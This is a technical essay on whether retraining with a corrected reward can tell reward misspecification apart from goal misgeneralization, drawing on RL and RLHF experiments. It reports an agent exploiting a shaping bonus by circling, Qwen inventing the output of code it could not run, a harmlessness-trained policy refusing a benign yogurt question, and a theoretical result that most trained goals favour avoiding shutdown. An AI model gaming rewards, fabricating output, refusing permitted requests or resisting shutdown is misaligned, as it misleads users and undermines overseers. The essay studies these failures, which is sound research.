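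ReQueST first has an agent explore at random, without collecting any labels, and uses the resulting data to model what states look like and how they change. It then generates sequences of states, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. For some sequences, the current reward model's predictions are uncertain. The model scores others very high or very low, and still others are unlike anything the user has labelled.

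Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a navigation task with a trap in one corner. In training, the agent started in the opposite corner, close to the goal, and rarely came near the trap. In the test, it started beside the trap. Methods that used feedback only on states the agent reached in training learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

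Suppose the labels had come from a written reward that did not account for the trap. If the agents never reached the trap in training, correcting the labels would change nothing for the methods that query only visited states. ReQueST would receive a different label the first time it queried the trap, and would learn a different reward. Conversely, states that the agent visits during ReQueST's random exploration don't affect the learned reward unless a later query happens to cover them.

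The experiment was designed to favour ReQueST, and the users were programs that knew the true reward. People may find invented situations harder to judge. In a car racing game, ReQueST worked best when the invented sequences had to be physically possible. This requirement limits how far the questions can differ from what the agent could experience.

### Rewards used after training

Two agents with the same weights can behave differently in deployment if they still use reward functions there and those functions differ. Planners use a reward function in deployment, and so do systems that generate several outputs and pick the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. If a language model writes ten replies and a reward function picks one, swapping the function can change the answer with no change to the language model.

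Replacing the true reward with the flawed one changes the output of best-of-N only if a different candidate scores highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output. All its values are wrong, but best-of-N picks the same output as it would under the true reward. A constant error can still change a planner's behavior. If every step earns an extra point and the agent can choose when to end the run, the planner will favor longer runs.

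Some agents keep learning in deployment, so they lack the clean break between training and deployment that Ngo and colleagues assume. Suppose the corridor agent keeps learning in levels where it starts in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 1. The first time, it walks right to cell 5 under either reward. The last step earns 1 under the written reward, which raises the estimate for moving right in cell 4 from 0.75 to 0.875, but it earns 0 under the intended reward, which lowers the estimate to 0.375.

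The agent's behaviour doesn't change yet. Under the intended reward, its estimates for moving right shrink towards 0 with repeated failures, but they never fall below its estimate of 0 for moving left. Without exploration, it would keep walking right forever. With ε-greedy exploration, it eventually wanders left, finds the coin and learns to go back for it. Swapping the reward therefore changes the agent's estimates at the end of the first run, but its behaviour might not change until much later.

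### The robot and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to drive to a target across lawns and dirt paths. Her reward function favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass, but it leaves out lava because the training world has none. The robot is then deployed in a world with lava and plans a route straight through it.

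The researchers built a grid version of this story, called Lavaland, with two forms of the omission. In the simpler form, the robot can identify each type of terrain, including lava, and the reward is a weighted sum over the terrain types on its route. Any weight on lava leads to the same behaviour in a world without lava. In the more realistic form, the robot gets 50 raw measurements for each cell. Alice fits a formula to 1,000 samples of terrain so that it gives 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Lava produces different measurements, and the formula returns an arbitrary number for them.

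A planner that takes the reward literally uses the value for lava whenever it evaluates a route across lava. In the simpler form, correcting the weight on lava can therefore change the robot's route immediately. In the realistic form, the scores of Alice's samples for target, dirt and grass were already right, so correcting the scores would not help. Alice would have to add samples of lava or override the formula's value for it.

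Suppose Alice had instead used the same reward to train a policy in the same lava-free world, then frozen the policy and deployed it without the reward function. Training would never have used the reward's value for lava, so retraining with the correct value would produce the same policy. That policy might drive into lava or swerve away, depending on how the network responds to unfamiliar terrain. If it drove in, the failure would count as a fault in the learned goal under the retraining test, whereas if the literal planner drove into the same lava because of the faulty value, the failure would count as a fault in the reward.

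Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They call the problem of working out the intended reward from this evidence inverse reward design. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights Alice intended, and $\tilde M$ the training world. They assume that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

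Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists how much of each terrain type lies on a route $\xi$. The average is over the routes the robot would take in the training world if it followed the written weights, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Alice is likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in training. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$. No training route contains lava, so the written reward leaves the robot as uncertain about the lava weight as it was at the start.

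The robot avoids the lava because the researchers' planner compares routes by their worst case. Uncertainty about the lava's weight would not be enough. Suppose a shortcut crosses one cell of lava, a detour over grass earns 0.4 less reward before counting the lava, and the robot considers lava weights of −2, 0 and 2 equally likely. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximizes average reward takes the shortcut. The researchers' planner takes the detour because the lava could reduce the shortcut's reward by 2. Correcting the written weight on lava would not affect this planner, because it already ignores that weight.

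In the experiments, this planner avoided lava much better than the literal one did. Both planners did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the three familiar terrain types. The literal planner did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target. The cautious planner had a harder inference problem, because it had to work out which rewards fitted the routes over the sorted terrain and how uncertain those rewards were. The researchers also note that such a robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava. They suggest that it could use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

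### The two layers of a learned reward

Alice's formula has two layers, the scores given to the samples and the values it returns for everything else. The reward used to train chatbots has the same structure. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard procedure. People compare pairs of replies from a starting model and say which they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then use its scores to train the chatbot.

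The reward model is the written reward here, because the chatbot is trained on its scores. A tester could replace the human labels with ones that reflect the intended reward and retrain both networks. If the labels were already right, retraining with the same seed would produce the same reward model and chatbot. The tester could instead replace the reward model's scores with the intended reward for every reply the chatbot writes. This could change the chatbot as soon as it wrote a reply that the reward model had misjudged. The two versions of the test can therefore give opposite results for the same failure.

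A reward model's scores can be wrong because human preferences are unclear or noisy, but they can also be wrong when every label is right. The model learns from one set of replies and then scores the different replies that the chatbot produces as it changes, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls "a second layer of generalization".

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained two kinds of reward model on the same labels, starting from the same language models and using the same loss function. The explicit kind calculates a score from the network's internal representation of a reply, and the implicit kind uses the probability the network gives the reply's words. After training to rank replies that agreed with a statement above replies that disagreed, both kinds ranked every pair correctly in the original wording. When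 the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right. This experiment used just eight handwritten replies. In larger tests the gap was smaller, and implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed.

Chance also affects the scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to one correct reply about who created Superman. Some of this spread may be harmless, because training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores for replies to the same question. One model can therefore score every reply higher than another model does and still rank the replies identically.

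More labels of the same kind may not solve the problem. Ackermann and colleagues show that if a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, then even with unlimited labels, the version that best fits the starting model's replies is generally not the one that best fits the replies the chatbot writes later. They instead retrain the reward model on the existing comparisons, giving more weight to replies the current chatbot would be likely to write. This produced better chatbots in tests on summarization and conversation.

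Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much true quality anyone can gain from a limited number of comparisons. In their model, the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in true quality between replies, $K$ limits how far the new policy may move from the old one (measured by KL divergence), $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit applies even if every label is correct. With $p = 1$ and no limit on $K$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 21%.

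The model assumes that knowing the quality of one reply doesn't help predict the quality of another, which is too pessimistic for real networks. Even so, the gains closely followed the predicted pattern when Aouad and colleagues trained real reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a much larger model in place of human judges.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that policies trained mainly for harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training rewarded such refusals, while a different reward model, not used in training, penalized them. The bad score may have come from people labelling too many refusals as good, or from the reward model extending sensible labels about dangerous questions to a harmless one.

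A reward model's accuracy on other data is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that reward models trained on answers from other language models improved on similar test answers but did not improve the policy's performance on the task. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how accurately they ranked replies. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted which reward model would train the better policy much more reliably than accuracy on a standard benchmark. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) similarly gives a mathematical bound in which one part depends on how well the reward model fits its labelled data and another on how well those data cover the policy's replies.

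Bad labels can also affect a reward model's scores on subjects that people didn't label. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred reply gave harmful advice in areas such as medicine or home safety. These models also scored harmful replies to general questions above harmless ones, while models trained on harmless pairs did not. Correcting labels in one narrow area could therefore change the reward for replies that nobody had labelled.

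The scores sometimes stay close to the truth. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model using a judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct as the reward. The judge had not seen this model's answers beforehand, and the answers changed during training. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, so training did not lead the model to answers that the judge consistently overrated. The researchers could verify this because they had an answer key, which most conversations with a chatbot lack.

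## Why unchanged behaviour does not prove that the rewards agree

If the written and intended rewards agree on every value consulted in training, retraining on the intended reward with the same seed reproduces the agent, including its failure. But rewards that disagree at many training steps can also produce agents that fail in the same way, so a failure that survives retraining does not show that the written reward was right in training.

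For example, suppose the designers of the five-cell corridor wrote a reward of −1 for every move left and 0 for everything else, instead of the intended reward of 1 for reaching the coin. The first time the Q-learning agent moves left from a cell, its estimate for that move falls from 0 to −0.5. Its estimates for moving right stay at 0, so from then on it goes right from that cell. After enough training it walks right from every cell, even if the coin is behind it.

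A tester now swaps in the intended reward and retrains. This produces the agent from the original corridor example, which also walks away from a coin behind it. The failure persists even though the two rewards disagreed on every step onto the coin and every step to the left. The tester can conclude that correcting the reward does not fix this failure, but not that the original reward was correct.

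### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how designers can add hints to a reward without changing which behaviour is best. Careless hints can lead to unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point and collected the bonus on every lap.

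The remedy is to give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to add to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent that earns a bonus by approaching the goal has to pay it back when it moves away. Over a run of $T$ steps, nearly all of the additions cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

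Final states have a potential of 0 by convention, and $\gamma^T$ shrinks to 0 in a run that never ends. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't influence where it starts. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

In the corridor, let cells 1 to 4 have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let the discount be 0.9. Cell 5 has a potential of 0 because the run ends there.

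| Reward for the step | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 (coin) | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.729 |
| Shaped | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −2 | 0.729 |

The two rewards differ at every step of the walk, and the shaped one penalizes the agent for reaching the coin. But walking straight to the coin is still the best policy. An agent that wandered forever to avoid the penalty would receive a total discounted reward of 0.

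*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies are adding a difference of potentials and multiplying by a positive constant.

### Other rewards with the same best policies

In a particular environment, many more changes are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which ones. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ have the same optimal policies if and only if there is a function $\Psi$ such that, for every state and action,

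$$\mathbb{E}\,[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s)$$

and the two sides are equal exactly for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$. The average is over the possible next states, and $\Psi(s)$ turns out to be the most that an agent can earn from $s$ under $R_2$.

To build a reward that meets this condition, one can choose any numbers for $\Psi$, give the best actions whatever rewards make the two sides equal, and give all other actions smaller rewards. For example, the penalty for moving left meets the condition with $\Psi$ set to 0 everywhere in the corridor, because moving right earns 0, which makes the two sides equal, and moving left earns −1. Shaping and rescaling cannot turn the coin reward into this one.

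An observer who sees more of an agent's behaviour can infer more about its reward. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that chooses each action with a probability that depends on how much worse that action is than the best one. An observer who knows the exact probabilities can work out how much worse each action is, as well as how the actions rank. This rules out most changes to the reward, leaving only shaping and changes that preserve the average reward for each action.

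Recordings of an optimal agent reveal much less about its reward, because they show its choices only in the states it visits. In other states, the reward could be almost anything, as long as it doesn't give the agent a reason to leave the visited ones. A tester who only checks whether one failure recurs has even less evidence.

### Why an equal optimum is weaker than equal training

Training algorithms learn from individual rewards, and training may stop well before the policy is optimal. Suppose the corridor agent walks straight to the coin once and training then stops. Under the original reward, its estimate for moving right from cell 4 is 0.5. Under the shaped reward, that estimate is −1, which is lower than the estimate of 0 for moving left. Starting from cell 4, next to the coin, the agent trained on the original reward takes the coin, and the agent trained on the shaped reward turns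 back. With more training, the second agent would also learn to take the coin.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives the original rewards but starts with Q-values based on the potential. Replacing a shaped reward with an unshaped one is therefore like changing the agent's initial Q-values, which the retraining test is supposed to hold fixed. A failure might disappear after this replacement even though both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

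Designers use shaping because it changes training. Klassen points out that if the potential of each state equalled the most reward an agent could get from that state onward, every state's best achievable value after shaping would be 0, which would make learning easy.

### The training-compatible goal set

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as the set of reward functions under which the trained agent would choose the best action in every state it visited in training. In CoinRun, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

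Krakovna and Kramar formally define these rewards only in terms of the agent's actions, although their description, "consistent with the training rewards", could suggest that the rewards have the same values in training. CoinRun gives 10 points for the coin. A reward of 3 points would make the same actions best, so it would also fit the definition, even though its value would be wrong at the end of every level. If ties count as best, even a reward of 0 for everything fits.

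Two rewards can agree on every visited state without both belonging to the set. Krakovna and Kramar write that rearranging the rewards of unvisited states keeps a reward in the set. This is true in CoinRun, because no move in a training level can put the coin somewhere else. But in the corridor with the gem, an agent that always went right in training would have received the same rewards under the corrected reward, even though the correction makes going left the best choice from cell 3. The corrected reward therefore falls outside the set.

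The set is useful for predicting behaviour in new situations, as Krakovna and Kramar intended. They assume that training gives the agent a goal drawn at random from the set, and prove that most such goals favour avoiding shutdown in a new state. The proof also assumes that future rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones and that the agent can't get back to any training state from the new one. For the retraining test, the set shows how little an agent's behaviour in training reveals about its reward. A similar ambiguity arises when several goals fit the same human feedback.

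### Offline learning from false labels

The corridor examples are contrived, but *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that false rewards often did little harm on standard benchmarks. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never tries anything itself. The researchers kept the recordings but replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on simulated walking robots and robot arms.

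In one task, a hopping robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. When trained on false rewards, an algorithm called ATAC often did better than the policies that had produced the recordings, and better than an agent trained only to imitate them. In some cases it also did better than the version trained on the true reward. On expert recordings of two walking robots, all five algorithms reached expert level with false rewards.

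Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism and biased data together. Offline algorithms usually assume the worst about anything the recordings don't cover. The researchers prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the labelled reward while staying within the recorded situations. In the hopping task, a recording ends when the robot falls, so the longest recordings tend to be those in which it did well. An agent that tries to stay within the recordings has to keep its balance, whatever rewards the labels assign.

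They also built a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. All three false rewards produced the same policy, which reached the key, whereas imitation failed.

The effect weakened or disappeared when the recordings lacked this bias. Every recording of the halfcheetah robot lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality, and agents trained with false rewards mostly did no better than imitation. When the recordings came from a wide mixture of policies, false rewards generally gave worse results than true ones. The results also depended on the algorithm: with false rewards, CQL failed almost completely on the walking task walker2d, while the decision transformer was mostly unaffected.

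The robot-arm results are harder to interpret. When trained on false rewards, the two most pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat imitation, but imitation often beat agents trained on the true reward. These tasks may therefore not have been a demanding test of learning from rewards.

If a tester replaces the reversed reward in the key-and-lava grid with the true one, and the true reward also leads the agent to the key, the agent's route may not change, even though every nonzero label had the wrong sign. Li and colleagues also warn that recordings may be biased against what the user wants, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. The failure would then survive retraining whether the original reward was perfect or badly wrong.

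### Language models and random rewards

Language models trained by reinforcement learning generate their own answers during training, so a fixed set of recordings can't explain their behaviour. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that one such model improved under rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with the GRPO algorithm. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. They compared this reward with four others on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which the model initially scored 49.4%.

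| An answer earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a chosen incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a result in a box | 13.8 |

The coin-flip reward disagrees with the correct one on about half of all answers, but it produced almost three quarters of the gain. For the third row, the researchers changed the set of questions as well as the reward, keeping only those on which the model's most common answer was wrong.

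They also varied the chance that a response received the random reward. Chances of 70%, 30% and even 0.1% eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points. With a chance of 0, the model did not change, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of equal rewards. The random reward and the constant 0 both make every policy equally good on average, so this is another case in which rewards with the same optimal policies train different agents.

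Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to an existing behaviour of the model. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and then made up the output, since it could not run the code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, much more often than its other answers. Training on false rewards raised the share of answers containing code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

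Models with similar scores can also behave differently. After 150 training steps, the model trained on correct rewards scored 78.2%, and the one trained on incorrect answers scored 73.6%. The first used code on 237 of the 500 problems and the second on 430. Suppose the designers regarded invented program output as a failure and retrained with the correct reward to see if it would stop. Under the correct reward, code use also rose sharply at first and only later declined, so the designers would report that the failure had persisted if they stopped early, but that it had diminished if they waited.

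### Disputes about the random-reward results

The gains depend heavily on the model. In the same experiments, OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models gained little from false rewards or got worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization* that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen's rate was 0 on problems published later.

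Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made it worse. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought the model up to the score it could already reach without its chat formatting. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the related objection that a model trained this way should at least beat the same model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

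Memorization is probably not the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards improved a stronger Llama variant, while a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test problems did not gain as much. They conclude that models that already answer most questions correctly are more likely to benefit.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the role of the starting model more directly. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully selected text. In each comparison, both versions learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written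 them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. The best of 16 runs took the later version from 13.5% to 80%. They also report gains on synthetic problems, which are hard to explain by leaked test data.

The training algorithm also matters. GRPO clips its updates, which limits how much one update can raise a word's probability. The limit is proportional, so a word that is already likely can gain more in absolute terms than a rare one. Shao and colleagues think this amplifies existing habits, and their runs without clipping did not reliably improve. But Chen and colleagues found that removing clipping often helped, and calculated that clipping's effect is too small to guide learning. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards can raise or lower a model's performance considerably. They also showed that in a simple bandit problem, GRPO favours options that were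 already likely, while an older algorithm, REINFORCE, does not.

The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause of the gains as an open question. In the abstract of their revised paper, Shao and colleagues now say that random rewards can produce gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The retraining test has a problem under any of these explanations, because they all attribute the gains to the starting model or the algorithm, and none requires the false rewards to match the correct ones. Replacing a random reward with the correct one changes Qwen's score modestly on MATH-500 but greatly on fresh arithmetic problems, so whether a tester sees any change depends on the model and the test.

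### Comparing the values directly

A tester who wants to know whether the written reward was right in training should compare each of its values with the intended reward. The training program can record every value it uses. Retraining also requires the intended reward, so the comparison needs little extra knowledge, and it avoids a second training run.

In the corridor with the penalty for moving left, this comparison reveals an error as soon as the agent reaches the coin. With reversed offline labels, it reveals an error at the first nonzero reward. With the coin-flip reward, it shows that about half the values are wrong. Retraining could miss the first two errors, and for Qwen it might make the third look minor.

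Retraining with the same seed is pointless if the intended and flawed rewards match on every training state. If they differ on some states, the differences may still be harmless, as with a shaped reward, or unrelated to the failure. Retraining is then worthwhile because it shows whether correcting the reward values changes the agent's behaviour.

A tester who retrains should add a run with a deliberately wrong reward. Li and colleagues propose such runs for offline learning, and *Spurious Rewards* recommends them as controls for language models. If the failure also appears when every reward is 0 or has the wrong sign, seeing it again under the intended reward is not evidence that the written reward was right.

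## What controlled experiments show about rewards that agree in training

In the best-known experiments on goal misgeneralization, researchers trained agents on the intended reward, so they had no flawed reward to replace and no reason to run the retraining test. The experiments still help in judging the test, because each agent is what a tester would get after correcting a flawed reward and retraining in the same levels.

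### Two comparisons

Comparing the written and intended rewards value by value shows whether retraining can change the agent. Comparing the intended reward with the behavioural objective shows how the agent failed. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because people call both kinds of mismatch "the wrong goal".

We can imagine that the designers of each experiment had mistakenly written a reward for the unintended goal. Correcting that reward could have changed the agent only if the two rewards differed somewhere in training. Whether or not they differed, the failure would have survived the correction, because the agent in the actual experiment learned from the correct reward and still failed.

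### Unintended goals that fit every training reward

In CoinRun, a reward for reaching the wall at the end of the level matches the reward for the coin throughout training. Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agent was heading for the wall or just moving right by making the wall permeable. The agent went straight through each of the 114 times it got there.

The training algorithm, PPO, also trains a critic, whose estimates of future reward guide the policy's learning. These estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic therefore assigned high value to being at the wall, whereas the policy acted as if the goal was to move right.

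A designer could turn the behavioural objective "the agent wants to go right" into several reward functions. A reward of 10 for reaching the wall would have matched the coin reward in training, while a small reward for every step to the right would have differed from it almost constantly. A tester who replaced the step reward with the coin reward would change the training rewards from the agent's first move, and would still get an agent that runs past the coin. Whether the test could change any training reward therefore depends on the reward function the designers wrote, which the behavioural objective doesn't determine.

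The same researchers built a maze in which a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When they later put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. A reward for reaching the corner would have matched the cheese reward throughout training.

In another maze experiment, the only object in training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and the agent earned the reward by reaching it. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the red line blocked its path to the gem. Occasionally the agent got stuck in a corner.

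A broader reward for any yellow object or for any line would have matched the actual reward throughout training. Training on either one would have produced the same agent, with the same preference for gems. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines, which makes the case difficult for definitions of the term.

In all these cases, someone has to judge whether the agent is pursuing a different goal or just failing. Langosco and colleagues tested one way to do this in a small grid, by calculating the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some square rather than from a policy with no goal. The probability was 99.99% both for a policy that always found the goal and for one that went to the goal's old location. It was about 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck elsewhere. The calculation separates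 wrong goals from incompetence, but it uses only behaviour and can't show whether the written reward was right.

### Unintended goals that the training rewards contradict

An unintended goal doesn't have to match the reward at every step. In Keys and Chests, a maze game that Langosco and colleagues also used, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

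In the test, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

In a training maze with three keys and six chests, where the real reward is 1 for each chest opened, an agent that collects and uses every key earns 3. A reward of 1 for each key collected would also total 3, but the agent would receive it when picking up keys instead of when opening chests. The totals match because the number of keys limits how many chests the agent can open. With six keys and three chests, the agent could earn 6 from the key reward but only 3 from the real one.

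If the designers had rewarded keys by mistake, correcting the reward would have changed training as soon as the agent found a key. The change might have been large, since a reward for keys alone gives the agent no reason to open chests. But the agent would still have collected useless keys, because the agent in the experiment did so after training with a reward for opening chests. The experiment is therefore an example of a failure that could survive retraining even if the original reward had been wrong.

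*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a similar case, Monster Gridworld. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and −1 each time a monster catches it. It gets nothing for picking up a shield, but when a monster hits an agent that has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. It therefore makes sense to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

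The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, but later in an episode trained agents have often destroyed them all. Over 100 test episodes, the agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples on average than the agent trained on 200-step episodes. It still collected some apples, and the researchers place its goal somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters".

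A reward for shields would have differed from the training reward every time the agent picked one up. The researchers note that training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, because the agent was rewarded for the apples it ate and never for a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in 25 steps. Although the two rewards differ at common steps, the best behaviour under each goal differs mainly when the monsters are gone, which the agent seldom saw.

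### Hints that are usually right

A language model experiment shows how often an unintended goal can conflict with the reward before training stops favouring that goal. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic prompts that each included a suggested answer. The model earned a reward only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion.

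The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right and, for each rate, trained three models on 1,600 questions each. They then asked each model 512 questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, to see whether its answers changed with the suggestion.

| Suggestions right in training | Questions with a wrong suggestion | Models that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
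|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 75% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 25% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 10% | 2 of 3 |

Models trained without suggestions got 99% of the questions right, so the arithmetic wasn't too hard to learn. With four options, following suggestions beats guessing only if they are right more than 25% of the time. The table fits this explanation, though three models per row is a small sample.

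When a suggestion was wrong, a reward for agreeing with it would have differed from the real reward if the model gave either the right answer or the suggested one. With 50% of suggestions correct, this could happen on about 800 of the 1,600 questions, and one model still learned to follow suggestions. The other two models in that row had the same reward and suggestion accuracy but didn't learn to follow suggestions, so a tester would learn little from retraining a single model.

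Soubki and colleagues keep track of such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for an answer with some trait, such as matching the suggestion, and 0 otherwise. $T$ is the share of answers with the trait, and $\omega$ is the factor by which one training update changes an answer's probability. If 40% of answers match the suggestion and an update makes each of them 1.1 times as likely, the share rises to 44% and the covariance is 0.04. A trait can spread without affecting the reward if some answers already have it and it tends to occur in answers the reward favours.

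The estimated and measured changes differed by less than 0.016 at the end of training, averaged over the three models at each level. For a trait of this kind the equation is true by definition, so the close match shows only that the researchers sampled enough answers. They also say that the equation accounts for past changes and doesn't forecast new ones.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The retraining test replaces all the rewards at once and shows only whether the failure comes back. A reliable breakdown of the pressures could help a tester explain why a trait such as following suggestions spread, even when the rewards were right.

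### More varied training levels

In several of these experiments, researchers got rid of the failure by changing the training situations while keeping the reward the same. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different shares of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When just 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much less likely to skip the coin in the test, and larger shares reduced skipping further.

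The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* varied the range of coin positions instead. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. An agent trained only with coins at the very end earned almost the same test reward when the researchers made the coin invisible, so it was mostly bumping into coins by accident. More varied training also fixed the problem in Monster Gridworld, where the agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen grids without monsters and behaved almost identically to the agent trained on 200-step episodes.

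The cheese maze required more variation in training than CoinRun did. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions made the mouse rely less on location, but it kept doing so until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that cheese near the corner still rewards the mouse for going to that part of the maze, whereas a randomly placed coin can be far from the end of a CoinRun level.

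A tester's verdict can also depend on when training stops, as with Qwen's use of code. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the training episodes and in a uniformly random place in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and later learned to go straight to the cheese.

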